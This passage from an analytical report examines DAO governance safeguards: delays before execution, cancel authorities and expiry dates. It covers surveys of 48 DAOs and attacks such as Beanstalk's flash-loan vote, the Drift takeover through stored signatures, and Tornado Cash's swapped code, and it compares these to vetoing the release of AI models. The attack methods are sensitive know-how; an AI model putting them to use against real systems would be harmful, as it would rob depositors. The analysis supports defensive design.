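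Dual Governance depends on depositors noticing a proposal and reacting within three days. If none of them object, the proposal runs on the fourth day. Many hold their stETH through an exchange, a lending program or a custodian, and need time to get it back before they can lock it. In simulations by the research group CollectifDAO, objectors succeeded in starting a delay far less often once the first threshold rose above 1.5%. A second team, 20squares, found that the mechanism mostly works against plainly malicious proposals but may not when the consequences are less clear. Alert depositors may also prefer to withdraw early rather than lock their tokens in protest, which leaves fewer people to start the longer delay.

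"Capture" here would mean someone buying or borrowing enough stETH to obstruct the DAO. A holder with 10% could force one rage quit after another, but Lido makes this expensive. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* explains that the withdrawn ether stays locked for a further 60 days after a rage quit, and that each consecutive rage quit adds 15 days, up to a maximum of 180. If the deadlock lasts a year, a tiebreaker committee of outsiders can execute the stuck proposals. Lido's *LIP-28* divides this committee into three groups, drawn from developers, companies that run Lido's machines, and the wider Ethereum community, and requires two of the three to agree. Like ZKsync's guardians, the committee prevents one group's refusal from becoming permanent.

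### Powers that end on a date

A sunset clause ends the power to cancel on a set date unless the DAO renews it. This limits the harm a captured council can do, provided the council cannot block the expiry. In the ENS design, the function that ends the power does not pass through the timelock's queue, so the council cannot cancel it. Removal of the role is not automatic, but any user can trigger it once the date has passed.

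The term of ENS's first wrapper could not be extended, so renewal meant installing a new contract. The current version has an extension function that only the timelock can call, so an extension needs voter approval and takes effect only after the delay. The new date must be later than the old one, and the wrapper must not yet have given up its role. The council cannot extend its own term, but it could cancel an extension that voters had approved.

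An expiry date can also leave nobody with the power to cancel. The first ENS council's power was due to lapse on July 24, 2026. Members voted down a renewal in June in a dispute over who should sit on the council, as The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reported. They approved a successor only days before the deadline. If that vote had also failed, ENS would have kept its two-day delay, but nobody could have cancelled a proposal during it. The outgoing council could have caused the same problem by cancelling the grant of power to its successor, which had to wait in the queue it controlled.

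Lido gave its emergency committee the power to switch off Dual Governance if someone finds a serious flaw in it, but set that power to expire on June 20, 2026. Four of the seven members can activate emergency mode, and five can restore the old system. Shortly before the expiry date, a post in *LIP-28 Dual Governance* proposed extending the power by a year, because AI tools were helping researchers find more and more flaws in code that had already passed several audits. All seven members agreed to stay on, and the extension went to a binding vote as part of a larger package.

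In both projects, the power's end date arrived while the original danger remained, and its supporters asked for more time. Because of the clause, they had to make their case again. Aave had no such date. *Community Guardian renewal*, an older proposal, called Aave's guardian a temporary solution whose duties would shrink. Those duties have narrowed, but Aave still has a guardian with the power to cancel.

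An expiry date for the power to cancel would be harder to choose if the promise covered a series of AI models delivered over several years. If the power expired partway through, no one could stop the release of the later models, which would probably be the most capable. If it never expired, a captured authority could withhold all of them.

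## Surveys of deployed systems and of attacks on them

The five DAOs compared above are well documented, but they do not show how common delays and vetoes are or how often they matter. Several research teams have counted both.

### Forty-eight large DAOs

In a July 2026 survey, Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs on Ethereum. They chose those with the largest treasuries in May 2024, according to the tracking service DeepDAO, and left out any that confined decisions to a small group of insiders or had not voted in the previous six months. They then read each DAO's documentation and the source code of its governance contracts, which the website Etherscan had checked against the running programs.

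| What the survey found | Number of DAOs |
|---|---|
| Votes take place on the blockchain | 24 |
| Votes take place off the blockchain | 24 |
| On-chain, with no delay before execution | 9 |
| On-chain, with a delay of 1 to 3 days | 15 |
| On-chain, with a named veto authority | 11 |
| No oversight by any trusted party | 15 |
| All three weaknesses that the survey identifies | 7 |

The survey does not report how many DAOs have both a delay and a cancel authority, but its totals give a range. Of the 24 on-chain DAOs, 15 have a delay and 11 have a veto authority, so between 2 and 11 have both, including ENS and Compound. Even among the richest DAOs, then, fewer than half of those that execute votes automatically have both a delay and an authority that can cancel during it.

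Somebody can cancel a proposed action in 38 of the 48 DAOs, including all 24 that vote off-chain. Of the 14 others, which vote on-chain, 11 have a veto authority, and in the remaining three only the person who proposed the action can cancel it. A proposer's right to cancel helps when an honest member finds a bug in their own code, but it does not protect the DAO against a proposer who intends to steal from it.

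The figure of 15 DAOs without oversight is two higher than the number of on-chain DAOs without a veto authority, probably because Lido and the digital currency project Frax each had two routes for approving a change, with a vetoer on only one of them.

Seven DAOs share the three weaknesses that attackers exploited at Compound in July 2024. Anyone can buy a large block of votes on the open market, no trusted party can stop a proposal, and nothing prevents vote sniping (casting a decisive block of votes just before voting ends). Only four of the 48 DAOs guard against sniping. Frax, Origin and Angle extend the vote by two days if it reaches quorum late, and on the last day of voting Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. In the other DAOs, members may learn only minutes before voting ends that a proposal will pass, so they have only the delay after the vote to react.

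The seven are Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex, and all of them had a timelock. *SoK*, a study of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), lists delays for March 2024 that come to three days at Cryptex and two days at the other six. (Its table gives the unit as blocks, but the numbers match the known delays at Uniswap and ENS only if they are seconds.) If Pahari and colleagues are right about these DAOs, a theft that passed the vote would be publicly visible in the queue for two or three days.

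Some treasuries are more tempting targets than others. Ampleforth's treasury held other currencies worth about five times as much as all the tokens delegated for voting. Uniswap's treasury held only Uniswap's own token, which would probably lose much of its value in an attack.

The surveys disagree about which systems have a guardian who can veto proposals. Feichtinger and colleagues mark Silo and Cryptex as having one, perhaps because they looked in the timelock as well as the voting contract. In 2023, Dotan and colleagues reported guardians at Compound and Uniswap, where Feichtinger and colleagues found none a year later. If specialists disagree about who can cancel a proposal, ordinary token holders probably don't know either.

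The survey of 48 DAOs is also an imperfect snapshot of May 2024, because two of its eleven veto authorities, those of ENS and Compound, date from that summer. Other DAOs may have changed their rules since. ENS appointed its council because it feared an attack, and Compound added a vetoer because it had just suffered one. The DAOs in most danger have the most reason to appoint a vetoer, so it is hard to learn whether vetoes work by comparing DAOs with and without them.

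### The veto hidden in off-chain voting

The 24 off-chain DAOs vote through Snapshot, a service that lets members sign their votes with their blockchain accounts without paying a fee, so more people take part. At Uniswap, the free trial votes draw more voters than the binding vote, although the binding vote draws more tokens.

However, a Snapshot result takes effect only if someone carries it out, and in almost all of these DAOs a multisig does this. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the thresholds: 6 of 11 signers at the exchange Balancer, 3 of 5 at the investment service Convex Finance, and 7 of 12 at the trading service 1inch. Convex's signers may refuse a proposal they consider harmful, even if it has won a majority and reached the quorum.

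If *n* of *m* signers must sign to execute a proposal, then *m* − *n* + 1 of them can block it by doing nothing. Blocking takes six people at Balancer, three at Convex and six at 1inch. They don't have to coordinate or share a reason, and a signer on holiday has the same effect as one who objects. At ENS, by contrast, five people have to sign within two days to stop an action. This hidden veto makes a missed cancellation much less likely, because a theft needs the signers' active help. But a wrongful cancellation is harder to detect, because it leaves no transaction and looks the same as a delay.

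In 22 of the 24 off-chain DAOs, the signers confirm the result and carry it out in a single transaction, so the action does not wait in a public queue between the two steps. The other two, the art marketplace SuperRare and the trading service CoW Swap, use optimistic certification. Anyone can put up collateral to declare that a proposal has passed, and anyone else can put up collateral to challenge the declaration. Holders of another project's token then decide who is right, and the loser forfeits the collateral. This resembles release unless cancelled, with a penalty for unfounded objections. But the token holders decide only whether the vote went as claimed, so a dangerous proposal that won its vote would still pass.

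Other powers to intervene may be undocumented. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) examined 16,427 DAOs on nine blockchains and found that unknown parties could control privileged functions of the governance contract in 665 of them (about 4%).

### Twenty-eight incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues searched papers, audits, news reports and social media for real attacks, and asked experts. They collected 28 incidents on four blockchains. The earliest was the 2016 theft from The DAO, one of the first organizations of this kind, and the latest was a theft in March 2024. A few were not attacks. In one case, a bug made a voting website record votes against proposals as votes in favor for more than three months.

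Their table lists 17 successful attacks, seven failed ones and four incidents that were accidental or still going on. The losses they could quantify total about $307 million, of which $182 million came from a single attack on the digital currency project Beanstalk. Because one attack can cause most of the losses, a cancel authority that stops most attacks may still fail to prevent most of the damage.

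Half of the 28 incidents involved control of a large number of tokens. Nine exploited faults in code, nine exploited voters' behavior or the websites they used, and four involved paying for votes. Some combined several methods.

Pahari and colleagues examined the same 28 incidents and judged that different governance rules would have prevented 16 of them, which they called governance attacks. Six exploited a bug in the governance contract, and in the other ten the attacker acquired enough tokens to win a vote. The researchers attributed the remaining 12 incidents to faults in the underlying financial program, careless checking by members, or problems such as bribery that no rules could eliminate.

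Five of the ten attacks by token acquisition failed. According to Pahari and colleagues, in each of those five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. They conclude that DAOs badly need such oversight. In one of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, a vetoer could also have cancelled the malicious proposal but did not.

These ten cases give a rough estimate of *m*, the probability that a cancel authority misses a dangerous action. If the other four victims had nobody who could refuse, an authority was present in six cases and failed in one, which puts *m* at about 17%. That is close to the invented figure of 20% used earlier, but six cases are far too few to rely on. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to 64%, which is too wide to tell whether an authority would miss very few dangerous AI models or more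 than half of them.

The cases are not a random sample either, and Pahari and colleagues do not list the ten, so readers cannot check how each attack ended. This matters because a party that could have vetoed an attack may never have had to. At Indexed Finance, an abandoned investment project, a buyer of tokens tried to seize the remaining funds in November 2023. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the attempt failed because enough members voted against it and the attacker had bought too few tokens. The project gave control of its timelock to a multisig only afterwards. So at least one attack of this type failed without a veto, and some of the five may have failed for similar reasons.

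The list of incidents leaves out attacks that were never attempted. Pahari and colleagues believe that a vetoer at Compound would have discouraged the attackers from trying. This is plausible, since buying hundreds of thousands of tokens is a poor investment if a committee can cancel the result. If vetoes do deter people, they prevent more harm than the list shows, and those who still attack may be the ones with some reason to expect the vetoer to miss the attack.

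The list and the survey also cover rather different organizations. Few of the victims are among the 48 DAOs, because many of the victims were small or nearly abandoned. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tend to be more at risk. The attacks may therefore be weak evidence about a well-funded authority with a single important job, such as checking AI models before release.

### Attacks that nobody had listed

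A list built from news reports will miss unreported thefts. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such thefts by scanning all of Ethereum. The study found 3,681 contracts related to governance and narrowed them down to 358 active DAO deployments with public code. These deployments had executed 10,190 proposals.

Cai and colleagues replayed the proposals on a copy of the blockchain to see what each one did, which worked for 89% of them. They then had a language model look for a passage in the proposal's description that justified each action. If a proposal described as a marketing payment also transferred ownership of a contract, for instance, the model would find no passage about the transfer and would flag it. They identified 69 malicious proposals that nobody had reported, involving more than 500 ether. The projects have confirmed nine of them. Another 475 proposals had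 descriptions too careless for voters to know what they were approving.

The study covers only executed proposals, so none of the 69 was stopped. They can't simply be counted as missed cancellations, because Cai and colleagues do not report how many of the DAOs had a delay or anyone who could cancel. But they outnumber the 28 published incidents by more than two to one, so estimates based on published incidents may well make DAOs look better defended than they are.

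A cancel authority could use Cai and colleagues' tool to check whether a proposal's description matches its code, which a timelock does not check. The tool can run as soon as someone submits a proposal, well before the cancellation window opens. On proposals that experts had already labeled, it caught 98% of the mismatches, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. When an attacker who knew the method rewrote descriptions to evade it in tests, about 20% of attempts succeeded.

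### How often people intervene

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied emergency powers of a different kind, such as pausing a program or freezing stolen funds. They judged that intervention was technically possible in 601 of 705 exploits and failures between 2016 and 2026. People intervened in 130 of the 601 (22%), but these cases accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion at stake. People apparently intervene far more often when a lot of money is involved, although many smaller projects may have had no emergency powers to use.

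In these cases the theft was usually already under way when someone raised the alarm. A cancel authority has the easier job of stopping an action that cannot start for another day or more. But nobody has lost money yet, so there may be no alarm.

Counts of ordinary cancellations are rare, but Pahari and colleagues report that nine Aave proposals had been cancelled after passing the vote and receiving certification. Dotan and colleagues had counted 109 Aave proposals by 2023. The two figures come from different dates, but they suggest that Aave cancels somewhat less than a tenth of its proposals at this stage.

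That seems frequent for an emergency power, and attacks are probably not the main reason. The example Pahari and colleagues cite is a routine change to the lending rules for one currency. They do not report who cancelled each of the nine proposals or why, so we cannot tell how many cancellations were wrongful. None of these surveys estimates *w*, the probability that an authority blocks something it should have let through, which is the figure a country waiting for an AI model would most want to know.

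## Attacks that a window stopped, missed or never met

Surveys count attacks but contain little information about their timing. In the best-known incidents, the votes, signatures and payments are timestamped on a public blockchain, so anyone can check whether there was a cancellation window, who could have used it, and what they did while it was open.

### A guardian overrules a majority at Venus

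Venus is a lending service on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum, and its code is partly based on Compound's. In September 2021, a group calling itself Team Bravo asked Venus's voters to let it run and fund the project in place of the original developers. The group wanted 1.9 million of Venus's XVS tokens, worth $60.8 million, over five years and promised 900,000 of them to people who voted in favor, according to The Block's *Binance Smart Chain's Venus Project squashes hostile takeover attempt* (2021). The proposal passed by 1.29 million votes to 1.19 million, although 16 accounts supported it and 39 opposed it. An account labeled "Venus Deployer" then cancelled it.

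Venus Protocol (2021) told its users that anonymous bad actors had tried to hijack the project. The news site ChainCatcher reported that the team said it had used a safety measure called the Governance Guardian against an attacker trying to gain control by bribery. If each vote stood for one token, supporters could expect a bribe of about 0.7 XVS for every XVS they voted with, paid out of money that the project had not meant for them. The plan won a 52% majority, but given the bribe, that result is weak evidence of what members thought of it.

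Still, the people who cancelled the proposal were the ones it would have replaced. They would have had the same power to cancel it, and much the same motive, if Team Bravo had been honest reformers. Pahari and colleagues record that the treasury survived but the majority's choice was overturned. Whether Venus counts as a successful defense or a wrongful cancellation depends on how much one trusts the original team. A supplier that could cancel its own promised release of an AI model would also struggle to be believed, even when it was right about the danger.

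Accounts differ on how fast the guardian acted. ChainCatcher reports that the vote ended on September 14 and the cancellation came on September 17, while The Block dates both to September 17. If the vote ended on September 14, the guardian took almost three days, which is longer than the minimum delay in Compound's code. In that case, the guardian may have succeeded partly because nobody had executed the proposal sooner.

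### No time between approval and execution

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to hold its value at one dollar. Its voting program had an emergency function that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately. On April 17, 2022, an attacker used this function to make about $76 million, causing about $182 million in damage. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker borrowed roughly $1 billion through a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy enough votes to reach that majority and carried out their own proposal at once.

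Beanstalk required a proposal to be public for a day before anyone could use the emergency function, so the attacker submitted the plan on April 16. But this wait came before the approval, when the proposal had almost no support and looked unlikely to pass. The attacker cast the decisive votes in the same transaction that carried out the theft. A delay after the vote would probably have defeated this attack even if nobody had been watching, because the attacker could no longer have repaid the loan from the proceeds within a single transaction, and it is much harder to raise a billion dollars for two days than for a few seconds.

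Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade with borrowed money, lost its users' deposits in an attack on April 1, 2026. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) gave an early estimate of the loss, and *Drift Protocol Incident* (BlockSec, 2026) traced $285.3 million to the attackers' account. Drift later put the loss at $295.4 million, valuing users' holdings at prices from just before the attack.

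A five-member Security Council administered Drift, and any two members could act for the whole council. Unlike the councils at ENS and Shutter, which can only block other people's decisions, this one could change almost every setting of the exchange. The attackers spent about six months getting close to the council. According to *Drift Protocol*, a report by Nexus Mutual, which provides cover against such losses, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared software that infected at least two contributors' devices. Two council members then signed transactions, apparently without knowing what the transactions did.

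On Solana, a signed transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. A feature called a durable nonce removes this limit, so people can sign offline and submit later. The attackers used it to collect signatures and keep them until they were ready.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11 | The attackers withdraw 10 ether from Tornado Cash to pay for the operation |
| March 23 | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two of them tied to council members |
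| March 27 | Drift moves to a new council multisig, which makes the collected signatures useless |
| March 30 | A nonce account tied to a member of the new council appears |
| April 1, 16:05 | Two stored transactions give the attackers administrative control |
| April 1, 16:06 | Large withdrawals begin, 31 of them in about 12 minutes |
| April 1, about 18:10 | Drift warns users not to deposit |
| April 1, 18:31 | Drift pauses the exchange |

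Once in control, the attackers registered a worthless token of their own as collateral, set its price through a data feed they ran, and raised the withdrawal limits to about 500 trillion. They then deposited the token and withdrew real assets against it. The research firm Four Pillars points out that a single transaction switched off all these safeguards, and argues that a separate delay on changes to collateral rules would have interrupted the attack even after the takeover.

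On March 27, five days before the theft, Drift lost the delay that could have exposed the takeover. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* says that Drift removed the delay by adopting a new council multisig with no timelock. Nexus Mutual and Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the Drift Exploit*, give the same date. BlockSec does not date the change but agrees that the delay was zero at the time of the attack.

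The length of the old delay is less certain. Choudhury describes it as "typically 24 to 72 hours", which sounds more like a general range than Drift's own setting. Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, an anonymous account, adds that the same move lowered the signing threshold from three to two. That does not fit BlockSec's timeline, in which two signatures were already enough on March 23.

OpenZeppelin's rule that only the timelock can shorten its own delay is meant to prevent a sudden loss of protection. But Drift replaced its whole multisig after a change of members, and the new one had no delay. The replacement presumably had to wait out whatever delay the old multisig had, so alert users might have noticed it beforehand, though it probably looked like routine maintenance.

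Nexus Mutual believes that a delay of 24 to 48 hours would have changed the outcome, and Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for the most important changes. Comparable Solana projects had less than 48 hours. Rekt lists 12 hours at the lending services Jupiter Lend and Kamino, and one day at Solstice. Even 12 hours would have given three council members whom the attackers had not deceived a chance to respond. A timelock starts counting when an action enters the public queue, so signatures collected a week earlier would only have put the takeover in the queue, where it would have appeared as a transfer of control to an unknown account.

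But a delay would have helped only if someone had read the queue. According to Rekt, the head of Helius, which runs infrastructure for Solana, raised the first public alarm, nearly an hour before Drift's own warning. Outsiders reacted quickly because hundreds of millions of dollars were visibly leaving. A pending change of administrator moves no money, and nobody had reacted to the nonce accounts, which were also public. A delay would probably have saved Drift's users, though less certainly than Nexus Mutual suggests.

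A different delay held up a small part of the stolen money after the theft. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) reports that Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, held back two of the attackers' transfers until late July. The two transfers were worth about $5 million at prices on the day of the theft. Most of the rest was in four accounts that the attackers controlled.

Drift says the forensic firm Mandiant confirmed that a group affiliated with North Korea was responsible. A committee that could stop the release of a powerful AI model would be at least as attractive a target. If it could only cancel, as at ENS, an attacker who wanted a dangerous model released would have to keep enough members from signing the cancellation. On a council that needs five of eight signatures, that means four people.

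BonkDAO looks at first like a case in which the people with authority to cancel a proposal missed an attack. The DAO manages a treasury for BONK, a joke currency on Solana. On June 30, 2026, an anonymous account submitted a proposal titled "Sowellian BonkDAO", presented as a plan to rebuild the organization. Its instructions included a transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK, nearly the whole treasury, to an account the submitter controlled. Rekt's *BonkDAO* notes that anyone who read past the title could have found the transfer.

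A proposal needed votes equal to 1% of all BONK, or about 880 billion tokens. On July 4 and 5, a second account bought and borrowed slightly more than that for about $4.4 million. It voted on July 6, and the final count was 882.4 billion in favor and 0.7 billion against. Voting closed at 09:42 UTC, and the treasury's tokens were transferred out in the same block. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) quotes the project's estimate of the loss.

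According to the security firm QuillAudits, the attack was possible because there was no delay between a vote and its execution, and treasury payments needed no approval from a council. BonkDAO therefore had neither a cancellation window nor anyone who could have used one. Ordinary opposition during the vote also failed to stop the attack. Voting lasted five or six days, depending on the source, but only seven accounts took part, in a DAO of about 18,000 members.

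Their inattention is easier to understand given that the proposal had almost no votes until the last day and seemed bound to fail. The attacker risked less than the purchase price suggests. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that the attacker withdrew the tokens used for voting, then worth about $4.1 million, as soon as the theft was complete.

BonkDAO acknowledged the attack a little over eight hours after the vote closed. The security firm Halborn says that immediate execution gave the team no chance to try to freeze the transaction. A one-day delay would have left time to react, but without someone able to cancel the transaction, members might still have been unable to stop the theft.

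Earlier in 2026, a similar proposal threatened hyUSD, a dormant fund on the Reserve platform. An attacker wanted to replace two of the fund's programs with unverified code, which would have exposed about $80,000 and some governance tokens. An automatic alert reached Reserve's developers when the proposal appeared. They warned token holders, who cast enough votes against it that the attacker gave up within 24 hours. The sum was small, and Hypernative, which sold the alert system, has an interest in the story. Even so, the two attacks had the same structure, and at hyUSD the developers knew about the proposal from the start.

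### Cancellations that nobody made

Yuan Finance is a closer match for the sleeping guardian, because its vetoer let an attack through. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoers must know about every open proposal and recognize the malicious ones before they execute, but do not explain why Yuan's vetoer failed to act. More time would have helped only if its members were slow, and they may instead have been deceived or have stopped paying attention.

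The failed attack on Indexed Finance in November 2023 involved a better-documented lapse. The attacker bought tokens over ten hours, submitted a proposal to take control of the timelock, voted for it and then sold the tokens before voting ended. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that the sale left the attacker with fewer votes than a proposer must hold. From then on, anyone could have cancelled the proposal. Nobody did, and only a narrow vote against the proposal saved the treasury.

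Because anyone could cancel, no one was responsible for checking whether it was time to do so. The attacker's balance was public, but someone had to compare it with the threshold during those few days. A named council at least has members whom others can alert or hold responsible.

An attacker can also wear down the people who are watching. At Synthetify, another nearly inactive DAO, an attacker spent three months preparing the theft and submitted junk proposals to see whether anybody would respond. The proposal that enabled the theft looked like the others and passed without opposition in October 2023, according to the security firm Neodyme. A longer window would have helped little, and might even have left more proposals in the queue at once unless the DAO also limited how many proposals people could submit.

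### Code that changed after the vote

When members of Tornado Cash approved a proposal, they approved the address of a small program, which the voting contract would then run with its own powers. In May 2023, an attacker submitted such a program and said it used the same logic as an earlier proposal that had passed. It contained one additional function, which let the attacker delete it. After the vote, the attacker deleted the program and put a different one at the same address.

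The voting contract ran the replacement on May 20. It credited accounts under the attacker's control with 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 for everybody else. The attacker took tokens from the voting contract, sold some of them, and then proposed to give control back. That proposal passed within a week, and the members recovered their DAO because the attacker had allowed it.

A longer delay would not have solved this problem. An attacker can make the swap moments before execution, so anyone who inspects the program before then sees harmless code. The function that let the program delete itself was there from the start, and with more time someone might have asked why. But the members had already missed it once, and the description gave them a reason not to look closely.

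The remedy is to lock the program's content as well as its address, or to check the program again just before it runs. In 2024, Ethereum changed its rules so that an established contract can no longer erase its own code in this way. Contracts that pass their work to a second, replaceable program are still open to a similar attack.

### Two days with nobody to cancel

In July 2024, Compound had a working timelock but no vetoer. A large investor known as Humpy had spent months trying to obtain Compound's COMP tokens for a group called the Golden Boys. Sigma Prime's *Common Vulnerabilities* gives the amount as 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million and enough to make the group Compound's largest voter.

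Two earlier proposals had failed, and fewer people voted against each new one. Pahari and colleagues found that in the four months before the final vote, 29 accounts had received about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges, and the attackers had borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Members discussing the threat on Compound's forum thought the group held around 325,000, less than half the true figure.

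Of the 682,191 votes in favor, 563,591 arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the final one came eight minutes before voting closed. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Opponents who had skipped the vote because the first two attempts failed had no time to reconsider.

The proposal then had to wait in the timelock for two days. Everyone knew about it and many members objected, but they had no committee to turn to, so they negotiated. Compound's side offered a scheme to share some of the service's profits with people who staked COMP, and in return the proposal was cancelled before anyone could execute it. The delay gave members time to prevent the takeover, though the attackers still won a concession. Compound later appointed a vetoer.

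A longer delay would have given members more time to bargain but no way to win. If every approved action waits *d* days, the attack can run *d* days after someone queues it. A counter-proposal submitted the moment the attack passes needs about two days of review, three days of voting and then the same *d*-day delay, so it can run only after about 5 + *d* days. That is about five days too late, however long the delay is. The attackers could also have voted against it with their 680,000 tokens.

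Defenders are in a stronger position if they act first. Six days after the first attack on Indexed Finance, another buyer acquired more tokens and submitted a similar proposal. This time the members could not outvote the attacker. But the day before, they had proposed handing the timelock to a program that nobody controlled, which would have locked the remaining funds away forever. Voting on that plan had begun before the attacker bought the tokens, so the attacker could not defeat it.

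Neither side wanted the money to be lost. They exchanged messages through the blockchain, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the project's escape to luck and unorthodox proposals.

### A delay that held back the repair

Compound's earlier crisis shows the opposite harm, a delay that holds up an urgent fix. On September 29, 2021, an approved upgrade changed the program that pays Compound's users rewards in COMP. An error in a comparison in the new code let some users claim far more than they had earned. About 280,000 tokens, worth some $80 million, were at risk. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said publicly that no one had a control to switch off the rewards and that any change would take seven days.

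Users kept claiming tokens in the meantime. On October 3, someone called a public function that refilled the program from Compound's reserve, which exposed about 200,000 more tokens, worth nearly $70 million. In all, close to $150 million was at risk. Some users returned tokens after Leshner appealed to them, so the final loss was smaller.

The timelock accounted for only two of the seven days; review and voting took the other five. Even without a timelock, a repair proposed on the day of the faulty upgrade could not have run until about October 4, a day too late to prevent the refill.

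Compound's pause guardian could halt new deposits and loans but not rewards. If its designers had given it a switch for rewards, it could have stopped the payments within hours while the repair went through the normal process. The emergency powers that Elem and Talmon studied work this way.

Compound's members also had a week to review the faulty upgrade before it ran, including two days in the timelock, but none of them found the error in time. The same delay then helped to keep the error in place. An escrow for AI weights could have the same problem if someone discovered a flaw in its release program. The people in charge would need a way to halt releases immediately, because a correction that had to wait in the queue might arrive after the weights had gone out.

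### What more time would have changed

| Incident | Time between approval and execution | Would a longer delay have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Venus, 2021 | Enough for the guardian to cancel | It was not needed |
| Compound, 2021 | 2 days | Probably not, and the repair would have taken longer |
| Yuan Finance | The vetoer did not use it | Only if the vetoer was slow |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | None | Yes, almost any delay |
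| Tornado Cash, 2023 | Enough to swap the program | No |
| Compound, 2024 | 2 days | Not without someone to cancel |
| Drift, 2026 | None | Probably, if someone watched the queue |
| BonkDAO, 2026 | None | Only with someone to cancel |

The two largest thefts, at Beanstalk and Drift, both happened where there was no delay. A delay of a day or two would probably have been enough to stop each one. There is little evidence for a longer delay, because no cancel authority in these incidents, except perhaps at Yuan Finance, noticed the danger and then ran out of time. Where a delay existed and the defense still failed, the members had no cancel authority, missed the fault, or had inspected a program that later changed.

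These are famous cases, however, and they may make short windows look better than they are. A committee that cancelled a theft with ten minutes to spare might never have told anyone how close it came. The quick alarms at Drift and BonkDAO also came after the money had moved, which is much easier to notice than an entry in a queue.

Most of the malicious proposals were easy to judge once somebody looked. It takes only a few minutes to recognize a payment of nearly the whole treasury to a stranger. The Compound bug of 2021 was harder to spot because it was a small error inside a legitimate upgrade, and a week of public access to the code was not enough to catch it. A dangerous capability in an AI model is more like that error than like the transfer at BonkDAO, so the two-day windows common in DeFi are a poor guide to how long to delay a model's release.

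## The ENS council: a dispute over who holds the veto

ENS set up its security council in 2024 so that nobody could buy enough votes to take the treasury. In June 2026, some of the council's members feared that a co-founder of ENS was about to do much the same with votes he already had, while he worried that they would use an emergency power to overrule a policy they disliked. Informed people disagreed about whether there was any attack to stop, which made this a harder test of the council than a plain theft would have been.

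### A treasury worth more than the votes that guarded it

In March 2024, the security firm Blockful found that an attacker could profitably take about $150 million from ENS. Blockful's *A hidden threat to ENS* traced the problem mainly to low turnout. In October 2024, the treasury held about $120 million in assets other than ENS's own token, while a typical vote drew 1.4 million tokens, worth roughly $24 million. An attacker who could buy that many tokens might get back five times what they spent, and could spend even less by borrowing tokens or paying holders to assign their votes.

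Voting opened two blocks (about 24 seconds) after a proposal appeared, so an attacker could buy ENS tokens, vote and sell them before most members had read the proposal. One unidentified account had been buying the tokens for more than 450 days and already held over 2 million, more than the usual turnout.

The council that ENS created in response could cancel queued proposals through the cancel-only contract described earlier. alextnetto.eth listed four situations in which it should act:

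- A proposal breaks the ENS constitution, five short articles on matters such as name ownership and the use of income.
- Voters approve a proposal with malicious intent against the DAO's survival.
- The voters behind it have a direct financial reason to act against the DAO's interests.
- It benefits only an attacker.

The council could also act in "similar cases", and alextnetto.eth called the list "not exhaustive", trusting the members' judgment. Relying on their judgment was probably adequate when the threat was an anonymous raider.

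### The plan for the treasury and the threatened veto

ENS Labs, the nonprofit that develops ENS, receives more of the DAO's money than anyone else. On June 19, 2026, its chief operating officer, Katherine Wu, published *[Temp Check] Next Era of ENS DAO*, a plan to move control of the treasury to the ENS Foundation, the DAO's legal entity in the Cayman Islands. One delegate valued the treasury at $100 million in ether and dollar-linked currencies, plus $250 million in ENS tokens. A board of five would manage it: Nick Johnson, who co-founded ENS and runs ENS Labs; Alexander Urbelis, who would leave his post as Labs's general counsel; and three outside directors. The existing Foundation board had chosen the candidates with advice from Labs's leaders.

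Wu argued that token votes suit a few large decisions, such as upgrades, but are a poor way to run an organization. Delegates were tired of voting on matters they had no time to study. Nobody checked whether the teams that received money delivered, and nobody could plan spending over several years. Mozilla and Signal leave such work to foundations. ENS's token holders would have more control than those projects' users do, because they would still decide on upgrades and prices and could appoint and remove the directors.

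Opponents objected that Labs had helped choose the board that would set its budget. Brantly Millegan, a council member who had written the documents explaining the DAO's purpose, said that managing the treasury was one of the DAO's two main jobs. The DAO had approved every budget that Labs had requested, so he did not see what problem the transfer would solve.

Johnson supported the plan and said he would vote on it with some of his own tokens. He then assigned himself an estimated 3.26 million votes, about half of all assigned votes, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*.

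On June 22, in the same discussion, Millegan gave his own test for an attack. He would consider the plan legitimate if it passed with wide support, including from delegates with no ties to Labs. If it passed mostly on the votes of Labs and its allies, against most other delegates, he would consider it an attack and prepare a transaction to veto it.

He needed three more signatures. At least four other members of the eight-person council publicly opposed the plan: Alex Van de Sande; Lefteris Karapetsas; Fire Eyes, a firm that had helped launch the DAO; and Alex Netto, who had proposed the council as alextnetto.eth. But their opposition did not mean they would veto it. Van de Sande called the situation a "governance failure" but said it was not an attack, since Johnson had every right to use his votes.

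### The vote on the council

The council's power was due to lapse on July 24, and Blockful had already proposed renewing it for two years. Johnson replied in *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council* that he wanted a council, but only one that would veto properly approved proposals only if they violated the constitution. He would vote against any council with a member who had said otherwise. Another delegate said more bluntly that enough members would probably use the veto to block the Foundation plan.

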